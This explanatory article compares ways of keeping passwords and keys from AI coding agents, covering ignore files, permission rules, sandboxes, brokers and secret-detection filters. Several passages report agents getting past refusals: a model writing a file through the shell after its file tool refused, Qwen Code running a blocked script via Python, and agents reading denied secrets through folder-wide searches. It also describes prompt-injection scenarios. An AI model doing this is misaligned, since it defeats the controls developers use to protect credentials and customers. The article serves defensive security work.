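# Keeping secrets from AI agents: denying access to files versus filtering output

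## How does a secret in a file reach an AI agent, and where can it be stopped?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by reading files, running commands and calling online services. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI do this inside a programmer's project folder, which often holds secrets as well as code. A secret is any information that grants access or must stay confidential, such as a password, an API key (the string a program sends to an online service to identify the caller), a private key or unpublished source code. Someone who wants an agent's help without handing over secrets has two broad options. Access denial stops a file's contents from reaching the agent. Output filtering allows the read, then finds and removes secrets from the resulting text.

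A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. When its output contains a request to read a file or run a command, the software around it, called the harness, executes the request and returns the result as more text, called a tool result. The model's context is everything it is currently working from, including the user's instruction, the earlier steps and every file and command result so far. The stored record of the session is the transcript. In most set-ups the model runs on the computers of the company that offers it, the provider, so the context has to leave the programmer's machine before the model can process it.

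### A project with three secrets

Programs commonly read passwords and keys from environment variables, which are named values a program receives when it starts. Developers often store these values in a file called `.env` in the project folder and set their version control software to skip it. This keeps the secrets out of the source code, which developers share with colleagues and sometimes with the public. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives a similar rule for the agent's own settings: project configuration that a team shares must contain no credentials.

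People often break such rules. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for MCP, the protocol through which agents connect to outside tools, and 2,117 of those still worked. A developer who follows the rule avoids publishing the file, but it remains on the disk in readable form, and a program running on the same machine can open it.

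For example, a small online shop might keep three secrets in its `.env` file: a live payment key, which can charge real customers; a database password, which gives access to the customer records; and a test key, which works only on the payment company's practice system and which the developer can revoke and replace in a minute. The shop's automated payment test starts failing with an authentication error, and the developer asks an agent to find out why.

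The fault could have several causes. The code may look for a variable under a misspelt name, in which case the names in `.env` are enough to find the mistake. The test key may have expired, or the test may be sending the live key to the practice system. To check either of these last two causes, somebody has to learn something about the values, though not necessarily the values themselves.

### Why the agent can open the file

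Operating systems decide who may read a file mainly by user account, and the agent runs under the developer's. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) notes that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access as its user, including secrets and logins. This is usually called ambient authority, meaning that a program can use any access available in its environment without being granted each item separately. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies the term to skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. In many frameworks, a skill can access environment variables, `.env` files and cloud credentials simply because it runs on the machine.

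Harnesses do put checks in front of this access, but the checks do not necessarily cover the shop's file. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's security documentation, the harness asks the user before it edits files or runs most commands. It runs `cat`, the command that prints a file, without asking. It also asks before its file tools read outside the project folder, and `.env` is inside. (Interactive sessions in the terminal now start in a different mode by default, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place.)

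*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the inheritance goes by comparing coding agents with operating systems. Ring 0 is the most privileged level at which a processor runs code, and the title claims that agents in effect run everything there. Of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, Li and colleagues judged that agents have 11 in equivalent form and lack 65, most of which are protections. They based many of these judgments on documentation, but also tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

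They found no isolation for credentials. Keys in environment variables and configuration files pass to every command the agent runs, every tool server it starts and every sub-agent, a further agent that works on part of the task. Under all three harnesses, a process could read the environment variables, including API keys, of another process belonging to the same user. Sub-agents also inherited their parents' write access. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes the same inheritance and explains that "the harness scrubbed nothing" before starting the new process.

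Li and colleagues then asked a model to read a secret of this kind. It printed the secret in five of five runs under Codex CLI and four of five under Claude Code, but masked the value every time under Gemini CLI. They attribute the difference to the model and not the harness, which seems right in that no code in Gemini CLI enforced the masking. But the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran under all three, so something in the surrounding instructions or tools presumably influenced whether it masked the secret. With so few runs, even five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent. The runs were also non-interactive, with nobody present to approve or refuse. The inheritance itself is much more certain, since it follows from how operating systems start programs.

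### The path of the live key

In the shop, the live payment key can travel as follows.

1. The model outputs a request to read `.env`, or to run a command that prints it.
2. The harness executes the request with the developer's access, and the operating system hands back the three lines.
3. The harness adds the lines to the context as a tool result.
4. The harness writes the result to the transcript on the developer's disk and sends the context to the provider, where the model works out the next step.
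5. The model's next output may carry the key onward, in a reply to the developer, in a commit (a saved change to the project's shared code) or in a network request to some other server.

Step 4 is easy to overlook because nothing appears to have gone wrong yet. Anthropic's *claude directory* page warns that if a tool reads a `.env` file or a command prints a credential, Claude Code writes the value to the transcript in plain text. The transcript is kept for 30 days by default, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Deleting the original file does not remove the copy in the transcript. When Li and colleagues had an agent write a note and then deleted the note's file, the text remained in the transcript under all three harnesses.

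How long the provider keeps its copy depends on the type of account and the user's settings. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Data usage* page gave a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers, and five years for individual users who let the company train on their data. Under the terms on Anthropic's *zero data retention* page, the company stores nothing after the response, with exceptions for legal duties and misuse, but only qualified enterprise accounts can get this arrangement. Claude Code redacts known key and token patterns when a user agrees after a survey to share a session's transcript, but the *Data usage* page mentions no redaction for the ordinary traffic between harness and model.

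Three measures can interrupt the path. Access denial acts at step 2, before any contents come back, so the live key stays in the file. The other two are forms of output filtering. Result redaction removes secrets from a tool result before the model sees it, though the tool has already read them. Outbound filtering removes or blocks secrets in what the agent sends out, when the key may already be in the model's context.

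| Measure | Where it acts | Context and provider's copy | Transcript on disk | Reply, commit or request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access denial | Step 2 | No key | No key | No key |
| Result redaction | Between steps 2 and 3 | No key, if the filter recognises it | No key, if the harness stores the redacted version | No key, if the filter recognised it earlier |
| Outbound filtering | Step 5 | Key present | Key present | No key, if the filter recognises it |

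The first row applies only if the denial covers every way of reading the file. This isn't guaranteed, because permission rules in the harness and sandboxes in the operating system cover different reads.

Outbound filtering comes too late for anyone whose worry is the provider. By the time the filter inspects a commit, the live key has already made the trip at step 4, and it may make the trip again with each further step, since the harness keeps sending the context. A developer who only wants to keep the key out of the public repository may not mind. One who has promised customers that no outside company will ever hold the database password has broken the promise before the outbound filter has run at all. (If the model runs on the developer's own hardware there is no provider's copy, and this objection falls away.)

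A secret can also reach the agent when a user pastes it into the conversation. Denying the agent access to the file doesn't prevent this, because the agent never reads the file. The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 stored sessions of an agent for security work. In the most common form of credential leak there, a user pasted the contents of a `.env` file into the prompt, typically with a short remark about carrying on from a failed run. Keys of one OpenAI type appeared under 112 usernames.

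### Three ways it goes wrong

Leaks have different causes, and a measure that works against one may be weak against another. The simplest cause is accident. *SlotGuard* (2026), which describes a tool that swaps secrets for realistic fakes before a transcript leaves the machine, reports an accidental leak found in agent session logs. A debugging command had listed the running processes, one of which had been started with an Azure OpenAI key in its command line. The key ended up in the transcript bound for the provider, even though nobody had opened a file of secrets. The shop's payment test could leak its key in the same way if it printed the full failed request, which includes the key.

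A second cause is overeager problem-solving, where the agent treats a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task. The clearest case in Li and colleagues' experiments involved writing a file rather than reading a secret. They asked for a file outside the project folder, with no attacker involved. Under Gemini CLI, the model created it with a shell command in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. In the shop, an agent that is refused access to `.env` might write a short script that loads the file and prints the key the test is using, which is a sensible way to debug an authentication error.

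In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists four places in a project where such text can sit: the README file, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically, skill files, and comments in source code. Suppose an attacker adds a comment to a payment library that the shop uses, telling agents to include the current configuration in any report of an authentication error. An agent that complies might post the contents of `.env` on a public page. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* traces the problem to Norm Hardy's 1988 account of the "confused deputy", a program that serves two masters and cannot keep their authority separate. A coding agent's masters are the developer and whoever wrote the last thing it read. Instructions from both arrive as text in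 one context, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

The causes differ in how much effort goes into getting the key. In an accident, the key appears in whatever form the program printed it. An overeager agent may try other routes to the file. An attacker can ask for the key in pieces or in an altered form to get past the filter.

### What denial and filtering each ask for

The standard advice in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving an agent's permissions from the task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test does not also get write access to the pipeline that builds and releases the software. Li and colleagues list least privilege among the mechanisms that agents lack, because the full set of tools is available by default.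 In the shop, the principle clearly rules out access to two of the three secrets, because finding the fault in a payment test does not require the power to charge customers or open their records. It is less clear whether the agent should have the test key. Since all three secrets are in one file, a measure that works file by file cannot withhold two and release the third unless the developer first splits the file.

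Denying access to a file keeps its key out of the agent's context, so the key cannot leak from there by accident or at an attacker's request. It also works without having to recognise what a key looks like. Anthropic recommends permission rules that deny reads of credential files. However, denial can hinder the agent's work. If the fault lies in the value of the test key, an agent that cannot see `.env` may have to guess or hand the question back. A broker, which is a trusted program that holds the key and uses it on the agent's behalf, eases this conflict for some tasks.

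The case for filtering is that developers use agents for debugging, and denying access to configuration files gets in the way. Result redaction lets the agent see a variable's name while hiding its value. But the filter has to succeed every time the secret appears. If it catches 99 percent of appearances, each independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in a hundred appearances is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This figure only illustrates why a good catch rate can still be a poor guarantee, because real misses are not independent. A filter that fails on one unusual format will probably fail on it again, and one that handles a format well may never miss it. How much one miss matters depends on the secret. A leaked test key wastes a minute of the shop developer's time, while a leaked live key may cost real money before anyone notices.

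## What does it take to keep an agent from reading a file?

A coding agent can reach a file on the developer's machine by two main routes. It can ask the harness for a built-in tool that opens files, or for a shell command, which may start any program on the machine. The University of Vermont warns users in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. It says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads. The agent can also cause a read indirectly, for example by starting a build whose script opens the file.

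Developers have four kinds of mechanism for closing these routes. From weakest to strongest, they are ignore files, permission rules, sandboxes, and a separate account or container in which the file is absent. (A written instruction to leave the file alone is not on the list, because nothing enforces it.)

### Ignore files

An ignore file is a list of file names and patterns kept in the project folder. The best known is `.gitignore`, which lists the files that version control should skip. Some harnesses use a similar list to hide files from the agent. Docker's *Ignoring files* describes one called `.agentsignore`. The harness leaves files on this list out of the agent's directory listings and search results, and its file tools won't read or change them. The tools first work out which file a path leads to, so the agent can't get past them by spelling the path differently or using a symbolic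 link (a file that points to another file).

Docker's harness also respects `.gitignore`, but only by leaving the files it covers out of listings and searches. The read tool still opens them when the agent asks for them by name. In the shop from the previous section, `.env` is already in `.gitignore`, but that would not stop the agent from reading it.

Even the stronger list applies only to requests that go through the file tools. Docker warns that `.agentsignore` "is not a sandbox," since an agent with shell access can still run a command that prints the file. Docker recommends the list as a default that keeps sensitive files out of view, and tells users who need a real boundary to restrict the shell or use a sandbox. The list should prevent many accidents, but it does little against an agent that looks for another way to read the file, whether from overeagerness or because of a prompt injection.

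Other coding agents have the same gap. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) quotes the makers of the code editor Cursor as saying that its agent's terminal and MCP tools cannot block access to files listed in `.cursorignore`. It also quotes GitHub on Copilot's content exclusion feature, which keeps files out of code completions and chat but does not work in Copilot's command-line agent or in its agent mode inside code editors. Anthropic says that a `.claudeignore` file has no effect in Claude Code and that users should move its entries into permission rules.

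### Permission rules

A permission rule is a setting in the harness that allows an action, denies it, or makes the harness ask the user first. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. The harness, not the model, applies the rules, so injected text cannot get around them by persuading the model to ignore them.

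The rules can match on a path or on the text of a command. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, a rule against reading a path covers the built-in file tools, shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, and files redirected into a command as input. If the agent asks for a symbolic link, the harness checks both the link and the file it points to. But the rule does not cover a command that reads the file without naming it, such as a search through the whole folder or a script that opens the file itself.

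A developer writing as jankovd describes running into this gap in *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*. The developer had set rules against reading the folder that held a project's secrets. During a routine task, the agent used a shell command to search a parent folder for the names of two settings, and the output contained both values. The developer noticed by accident and later moved the secrets to a vault. The post is undated and may describe an older version of Claude Code, but Anthropic's current documentation still lists folder-wide searches among the reads that the rules miss. The shop's agent could easily do the same. If it suspects a misspelt variable name, the obvious step is to search the project for that name, and the matching line in `.env` also contains the key.

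Rules that match a command's text are weaker still, because the model writes that text and can vary it. A rule that blocks a particular program does not match if the command starts that program by its full path or from inside another shell. Anthropic says such a rule covers the form of the command Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

A developer can also get a path rule wrong without noticing. In Claude Code, a pattern that begins with a single slash starts from a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule, not from the top of the disk. A rule for `/secrets/**` in a developer's personal settings protects a folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory and leaves the project's `secrets` folder open. It seems worth testing each rule on a dummy file before relying on it.

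### Sandboxes

A sandbox moves the check from the harness to the operating system. For its sandbox, Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Both restrict a process while it runs, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. The operating system stops a folder-wide search or a script from reading the file, just as it stops a command that prints it.

The sandbox blocks files by path, and in Claude Code it applies only to shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic, the tools that run outside it include the built-in file tools, local MCP servers, and hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points in a session. If a developer blocks `.env` only in the sandbox's settings, the built-in read tool can still open it. A permission rule against reading `.env` works better because Claude Code also adds the paths from permission rules to the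 sandbox's configuration, so the rule covers both the file tools and the shell when the sandbox is on.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, its default settings still let commands read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block, so the developer has to list them. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside the Linux subsystem.

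Some commands can also run outside a working sandbox. Because some tools fail inside it, a developer can exempt commands by name. An exempted command runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full access, and if it runs a script from the project folder, the agent can edit that script first. A command that fails inside the sandbox may also get a second attempt outside it. Depending on the mode, a person or a second model reviews the retry, but if a rule already allows the command, the retry runs without review. A developer can reduce these risks by turning off retries and keeping the list of exemptions short.

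### Keeping the file somewhere else

The strongest way to deny access is to run the agent where the file does not exist, or under a user account without permission to open it. A container is an isolated environment with its own view of the file system, made up of the folders someone has mounted, or made visible, inside it. A virtual machine adds further isolation by having its own operating-system kernel. According to Anthropic's comparison of the options, running all of Claude Code inside either one puts the file tools, hooks and MCP servers behind the same boundary as the shell.

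Running an agent in a container does not guarantee that the file is absent, which is what matters here. The agent needs the project folder, so the developer mounts it, including `.env`. Anthropic advises users to review which credentials are reachable inside the container, and adds that isolation does not change what is sent to the model.

An agent may also find copies of a secret outside the blocked file. If somebody committed `.env` and later deleted it, the file is still in the project's version history, which is usually in the same mounted folder. The developer may also have passed a key into the container as an environment variable.

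Leaving a file out of the container has a drawback, which is that no other program there can read it either. The shop's payment test needs a key to authenticate, so it fails for a new reason if `.env` is gone. The developer can easily fix this by putting a second `.env` in the container with only the test key and leaving the live key and the database password outside. But sometimes a program needs the same file that the agent must not read, so the file has to stay in the container.

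### A file that the compiler must read

Roy's study is about this situation. Roy works on numerical simulation at the University of Iowa and uses Claude Code on a flow solver, a program that computes the motion of fluids. The agent edits the code, builds it with a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Some of the solver's modules contain the group's own models of materials and chemical reactions. Parts of these are unpublished, and others came under licences that let the group publish results but not pass on the algorithms. The solver does not build without these modules, so Roy wanted to keep the files from the agent while still letting the compiler read them.

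Roy defines the agent broadly to include the model's context, the file tools, the shell and everything started from it, the hooks, and any MCP server that the harness calls, since each of these can expose text to the model. The protected text must not reach the context or the transcript through any of them, except that a compiler error may quote the line it rejects, because the agent needs the message to do its job. Roy writes as an ordinary user, who cannot alter the harness or install a security policy in the operating system's kernel, and does not claim to stop a determined attacker.

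Roy then listed fifteen routes through which a protected file's contents could reach the agent, and worked out which mechanism would block each one. Three of the routes came from a 2003 catalogue of indirect paths to a resource, and one came from a public demonstration against Claude Code. The container blocked none of them, because the protected files were inside the mounted project folder. The permission rules and the sandbox each blocked some of the routes, as follows.

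| Kind of route | Number | Permission rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed command that names the file | 2 | Block | Block |
| A shell read that does not fit the listed commands | 7 | Miss | Block |
| The harness's built-in file-reading tool | 1 | Block | Miss |
| A read by a program that the rules already allow, or by a hook or MCP server | 5 | Miss | Miss |

The seven routes in the second row get past the command rules in one of three ways: the read involves no command name, the text where the rule expects the protected path contains something else, or the program runs under a name that is not on the list.

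The five routes that neither mechanism blocks all go through something the developer has deliberately set up or permitted. A build script can read the file and print it, and an MCP server or a hook can also read it. The version control tool can print an earlier saved copy from the project's history, which it finds without using the path that the rules name. The compiler can print the source code it has read instead of translating it. Roy considers this last route the most important because it uses the compiler's permission to read the file, which the build needs in order to work.

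Most of the table is inferred rather than tested. It has 60 cells, for fifteen routes and four mechanisms (the fourth is a plain-language instruction file). Four cells come directly from the rules Roy had installed, and five repeat Anthropic's statements about what its mechanisms cover. Another 21 are Roy's reasoning from those statements or from how shells work. The remaining 30 follow from the set-up, since the container holds all the protected files and the instruction file enforces nothing. Roy had seen only two of the routes refused in practice, both in the top row and both on a decoy, and did not run the other thirteen. Nobody else checked the classification.

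Judging by Anthropic's November documentation, the second row also seems partly out of date. A path rule now covers redirected input and follows symbolic links, and Roy lists both kinds of route among the seven that only the sandbox blocks. Roy also argues that the two mechanisms cannot be combined into one policy, whereas Anthropic says that Claude Code merges the paths from both. Roy does expect individual cells to change between releases. I see no comparable change for the bottom row. According to the documentation, hooks and MCP servers are still outside the sandbox, and a sandbox that stops the compiler from reading the file also breaks the build.

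### Complete mediation

Roy connects the bottom row to complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access to every object, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper. The principle allows one mechanism to guard the file tools and another to guard the shell, as long as every read goes through at least one of them. In Roy's deployment, five kinds of read go through neither.

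Roy's deny list shows that adding rules is a hard way to keep an agent from reading a file. Over five weeks, Roy revised the list four times during ordinary use, trying to protect the same two paths, a directory and a single file. The list grew from 14 rules to 488, then 540, 556 and 586. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names, and the last added none.

These numbers don't mean the list was nearing completion. The final revision added 30 rules because the existing rules for fifteen commands covered the directory but not the file. Each rule names one command and one target, so no rule could require the same protection for both targets, and nothing checked that the protections matched. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory, which fixes this mistake. But adding more commands to the list would not have closed the five uncovered routes, because they go through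 programs that the list has to allow.

The rules also blocked work unrelated to the protected files. Roy searched the session transcripts from seven weeks in June and July 2026 and found 64 refused commands. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and the harness refused the whole line although only one command broke a rule. In a typical case, the agent asked to delete the old build folder, configure the project and compile it, and the rule against deletion stopped all three steps.

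Only four of the 64 refusals were classed as involving protected files. Another 28 came from limits on where the agent could work, 26 from rules against destructive commands, and five from deliberate tests, while one fitted no category. Four is a minimum, because Roy's sorting method applied the protected-files category last. None of the 64 blocked ordinary work on the protected files. But the record gives little evidence of how often denial would hinder a group that edits such files every day, and it leaves out refusals by the built-in file tools.

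The best evidence on actual attacks comes from *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,500 runs of coding tasks across six harnesses, all using the same model. The researchers planted misleading text in the project, or in the tools and services it used, to present harmful actions as necessary steps. They then compared each security setting on and off. The results show how much two settings with the same purpose can differ, but not how often denial keeps a key out of the context, because the benchmark does not measure whether an agent reads a secret.

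In the tests of path restrictions, the attacks tried to write or delete files outside the permitted folders. Across the four harnesses that could run with the restriction on and off, the average share of attack effects that succeeded fell from 95.0 to 46.9 percent. The share fell from 100 percent to zero under Codex CLI and from 90 percent to zero under gptme, an open-source harness, but it stayed at 97.5 percent under Claude Code and barely changed under Qwen Code. One likely reason the restriction had little effect under those two is that the attacks had the agent run a helper script, which a restriction on file tools alone would not stop. These results don't apply directly to reading secrets. The Codex CLI setting that stopped all of these writes leaves reads broadly open, so it would not have protected the shop's `.env`.

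In the scenario closest to a test of secrets, planted text told the agent to copy a signing key as part of a validation step. This was one of two tasks used to test lists of forbidden commands. Across both tasks, the lists cut successful attack effects from 41.7 to 1.3 percent in the four harnesses compared. With the lists on, the agents' reports under Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot no longer contained material from the key. This is a much better result than Roy's experience would suggest. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and a list works well when the attack uses a command on it. An attacker who knew the list could choose a different method.

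Zhu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent found such a route by itself. Qwen Code, which was using a list of allowed commands, refused to run an unauthorised checking script. The agent finished the legitimate validation, then ran the script anyway through a Python interpreter, which was on the list. The script wasn't necessary, since the agent completed the same task without it in another run. Zhu and colleagues also cite Saltzer and Schroeder here, and recommend that harness makers test the alternative paths to whatever they protect.

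### Which program is reading, and why?

Even if every read were checked, the check would have to distinguish the compiler's read from the agent's, which the mechanisms available to Roy can't do. The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, under the same user account and in the same container, and both reads open the same path. A path rule must therefore allow both reads or block both. If it allows them, the agent can get the contents through the compiler, and if it blocks them, the build fails.

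The reads differ in purpose. Security researchers call this type of rule purpose-based access control, in which permission depends on the intended use of the data. Roy takes the idea from Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li, who published it for databases in 2008. They considered three ways for a system to determine the purpose of a request. It can ask the requester, which works only if the requester is trustworthy. It can register a program for a fixed purpose, which fails when the program does more than one thing. Or it can try to infer the purpose, which is hard to do accurately.

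Telling the agent in an instruction file to leave the modules alone amounts to the first approach. Exempting the build from the deny list is the second, and it fails for the reason Byun and Li gave, since a compiler can also print a file. An operating system cannot detect why a process opens a file, but it can detect which process opened it, which process started that one, and where the output goes. Roy complains that none of the mechanisms an ordinary user can set up uses even these substitutes for purpose.

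More powerful systems can give each program different access to the same file. In 1985, Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed type enforcement, in which a table lists what each running program may do to each kind of file. The system refuses anything not in the table, so an auditor can check the whole policy by reading it, whereas a deny list permits whatever its author forgot. Linux includes a version called SELinux, which could stop the agent from reading a file while still letting the compiler read it, but only an administrator can install the policy.

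Even then, the agent could have the compiler print the file. Roy illustrates this difficulty using ActPlane, a 2026 system that tracks which process started which. If the agent starts the compiler, the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions and the build fails. If the policy exempts the compiler, the agent can start it and read what it prints.

From this, Roy derives four requirements for a check that would work:

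1. It has to run when a program opens the file. At the moment a command starts, the system knows the program but not yet which files it will open.
2. The permission must not pass to programs that the permitted reader starts.
3. The agent must not be able to obtain the permission simply by starting the permitted reader. Roy found no system that meets this requirement.
4. The check has to limit what the permitted reader can hand back to the agent.

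The fourth differs in kind from the others because it concerns which parts of a file the compiler may include in its output after reading it, not whether the compiler may open the file.

### A broker for builds

There is an arrangement that an ordinary user can set up and that comes close to the rule. The protected modules go under a second user account, outside the part of the file system that the agent can see. A broker, here a small trusted program running under that account, does the builds. The agent sends it the name of a version of its own code and nothing else. The broker combines that version with the protected modules, follows a build script that the agent cannot edit, and returns a filtered result. (The same idea for passwords and API keys, where the broker makes a request instead of building a program, is easier in some respects and has its own section.)

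This closes the direct routes, because the file is absent from the agent's environment and the agent no longer chooses how the compiler runs. But an error message in the reply may still include a line from a protected module, so denying access to the file also requires filtering the build's output. Roy concludes that this filter "is therefore the actual security control".

The filter also determines how useful the agent is. If the broker reports only whether the build passed or failed, nothing leaks through the messages, but the agent cannot see what to correct. The full message lets the agent work normally, but the agent also sees the line it quotes. Someone other than the agent also has to maintain the build script. Roy recommends the broker where the protected modules are stable and separate from the code that the agent edits. If the modules are under development, the broker removes the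 cycle of editing, building and fixing that made the agent worth using.

Like error messages, the finished program can reveal protected content. It contains the numerical constants of the models it implements, the names of routines and, if the developers build it with debugging information, file paths and line numbers. The developers can strip out the names and the debugging information, but not the constants, which the program needs to run. A group that distributes a compiled version of a proprietary model takes the same risk, and somebody with enough patience might reconstruct part of the model from it. Roy's deployment does not use the broker. It lets the agent see the error messages and leaves the compiler route open, and Roy advises anyone with a similar set-up to assume that protected content can leak through the build.

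The shop has a small version of the same problem. The payment test has to read the test key, just as the compiler has to read the modules, and its output can expose the key to the agent even if the developer has blocked every direct read of `.env`. Filtering is easier in the shop, though, because the key is one fixed string that the developer can look up in advance. In the solver, almost any line of a protected module, or a single constant, could be worth hiding.

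## What does output filtering catch, and what does it miss?

An output filter can keep the shop's test key out of the model's context only if it recognizes the key among everything else the payment test prints.

Printed output is the main way that agent skills leak credentials. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* examined 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP, and found 520 that leaked. The leak was deliberate in 83 of these and careless in the other 437. Debug logging accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 faults in the careless skills, or 73.5 percent. A leftover print statement does little harm when only the developer sees the screen, but an agent's harness captures the output and adds it to the context. One skill printed the tokens that gave it access to a user's Google account, so denying the agent a credentials file would not have helped.

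Of the 437 careless skills, 107 had credentials written directly into their code or documentation, where no rule about `.env` applies. Code that an agent helps to write can have the same problem. The security company GitGuardian found that commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025 leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate on public GitHub, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026). This does not show that the agent caused the difference, because people who use one may build more prototypes and connect more services. The article attributes the leaks to the speed of the work. A filter that checks each commit can block a key whether a person or an agent wrote it.

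Developers mostly have to add such a filter themselves. In November 2026, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said the product had historically "not done secret scrubbing" and that his team was looking into basic secret scanning (iTnews, *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*).

### Known formats

Suppose the shop's payment company starts every live key with `pay_live_` and every test key with `pay_test_`, and that `.env` contains these lines:

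```
PAYMENT_LIVE_KEY=pay_live_q7Zr2Xw9LkT4vBn8
PAYMENT_TEST_KEY=pay_test_m3Hc6YdR1pGs5JfW
DATABASE_PASSWORD=shop2026
```

A format rule describes what all keys of one type have in common. The rule `pay_live_[A-Za-z0-9]{16}` matches the prefix `pay_live_` followed by sixteen letters or digits. When a program prints the file, the filter checks the output against each rule and replaces any match with a label such as `[live payment key]`. Many real services use prefixes for their keys, including OpenAI (`sk-`) and Amazon (`AKIA`).

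The filter matches keys by their format, which must be specified in advance, so it catches even a key created a minute ago. It can hide the live key and leave the test key visible, which a rule that denies the whole file cannot do. If the test is sending the live key to the practice system by mistake, the agent can tell from the label.

False alarms are rare when keys have a distinctive prefix and a fixed length, and most come from made-up keys in documentation. The skills researchers discarded matches that contained placeholders such as `your-api-key-here` and ignored anything in a code comment. Ignoring comments made sense for their purpose, but it would be risky in a filter, because developers often disable a line by commenting it out and leave a working key in it.

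A scanner can reduce false alarms further by trying each suspected key on the service that issued it, but this takes time and works only if the scanner can identify that service. GitGuardian warns that some sensitive credentials match no known pattern or cannot be checked automatically, yet still give access, according to Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* (2026). The shop's database password is one example, because it has no prefix or fixed length and the database accepts connections only from the shop's own server.

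### Randomness

Services generate keys at random, while people choose most of the other text in a project. A filter can therefore look for strings that seem random, whatever service they belong to. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which for a string of characters is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and the sum runs over the different characters in it. The result is in bits per character. A string that repeats one character scores zero, and a string in which every character is different scores log₂ of its length.

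The sixteen characters after the live key's prefix are all different, so their entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In the password `shop2026`, the character 2 appears twice and six others appear once each, so the entropy is 6 × (1/8 × 3) + (2/8 × 2) = 2.75 bits. A filter that flags anything above 3.5 bits would catch the key and miss the password.

Part of the gap comes from a difference in length. A string of eight characters can score at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so this filter would miss every eight-character password, even a randomly generated one. The gap is smaller among strings of equal length. The harmless name `payment_test_url` has sixteen characters and scores 3.45 bits, just below the threshold. The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so the first sixteen letters of the alphabet score 4 bits, the same as the key.

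An entropy filter doesn't rely on known formats, only on a threshold and usually a minimum length. But it also flags harmless strings that are random or look random. Software projects contain many of these, including checksums, identifiers of saved versions, and compressed images stored as text. If the filter hides them, the agent may lose information it needs, such as which version of the code introduced a bug.

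Filters can use the text next to a string to judge whether it is a secret. A value after `DATABASE_PASSWORD=` is probably a password even if it looks like an ordinary word. This works well in a settings file, where every value has a name, but less well in an error message that prints the password by itself.

### A list of known secrets

An exact-matching filter loads the three values from `.env`, through an account the agent cannot use, and searches every output for them. Of the methods so far, only this one finds `shop2026` wherever a program prints it. The skills researchers used the same idea in their experiments, giving each skill fake credentials with a unique marker so that any appearance of the marker showed which skill had leaked and in which run.

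The researchers knew every credential because they had created them all. A developer's list will be less complete because it omits tokens that a service issues while a program is running, like the Google tokens mentioned above. It also goes out of date when somebody replaces a key, though a central secret store can keep it current, since the store hands out the secrets. The filter holds a copy of every secret it protects, so it has to run where the agent cannot read its memory or files.

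Exact matching raises false alarms when a secret is also a common word. If the database password were `postgres`, the filter would remove the name of a popular database program from every message. It would also reveal the password, because `postgresql` would become `[database password]ql`, and anyone who saw that could guess the missing letters. A long random password avoids both problems.

The table shows how these methods would treat four strings that might appear in the output of the payment test. The entropy column uses the threshold of 3.5 bits.

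| String | Format rule | Entropy | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live payment key | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Database password `shop2026` | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Random login token issued during the test | Missed, unless it has a known prefix | Caught | Missed |
| Identifier of a saved code version (harmless) | Ignored | Usually a false alarm | Ignored |

A filter that combines all three would catch every secret in the table, at the price of the false alarm in the last row.

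### Classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a piece of text is to contain a secret. It can use the surrounding words, so it might detect the password in a note saying that the database login is now shop2026. Format and entropy rules would miss this, and so would exact matching if the password was new. A classifier needs no list of secrets, but it needs training examples that resemble the text it will filter, and somebody has to decide how high the estimated likelihood must be before text is hidden.

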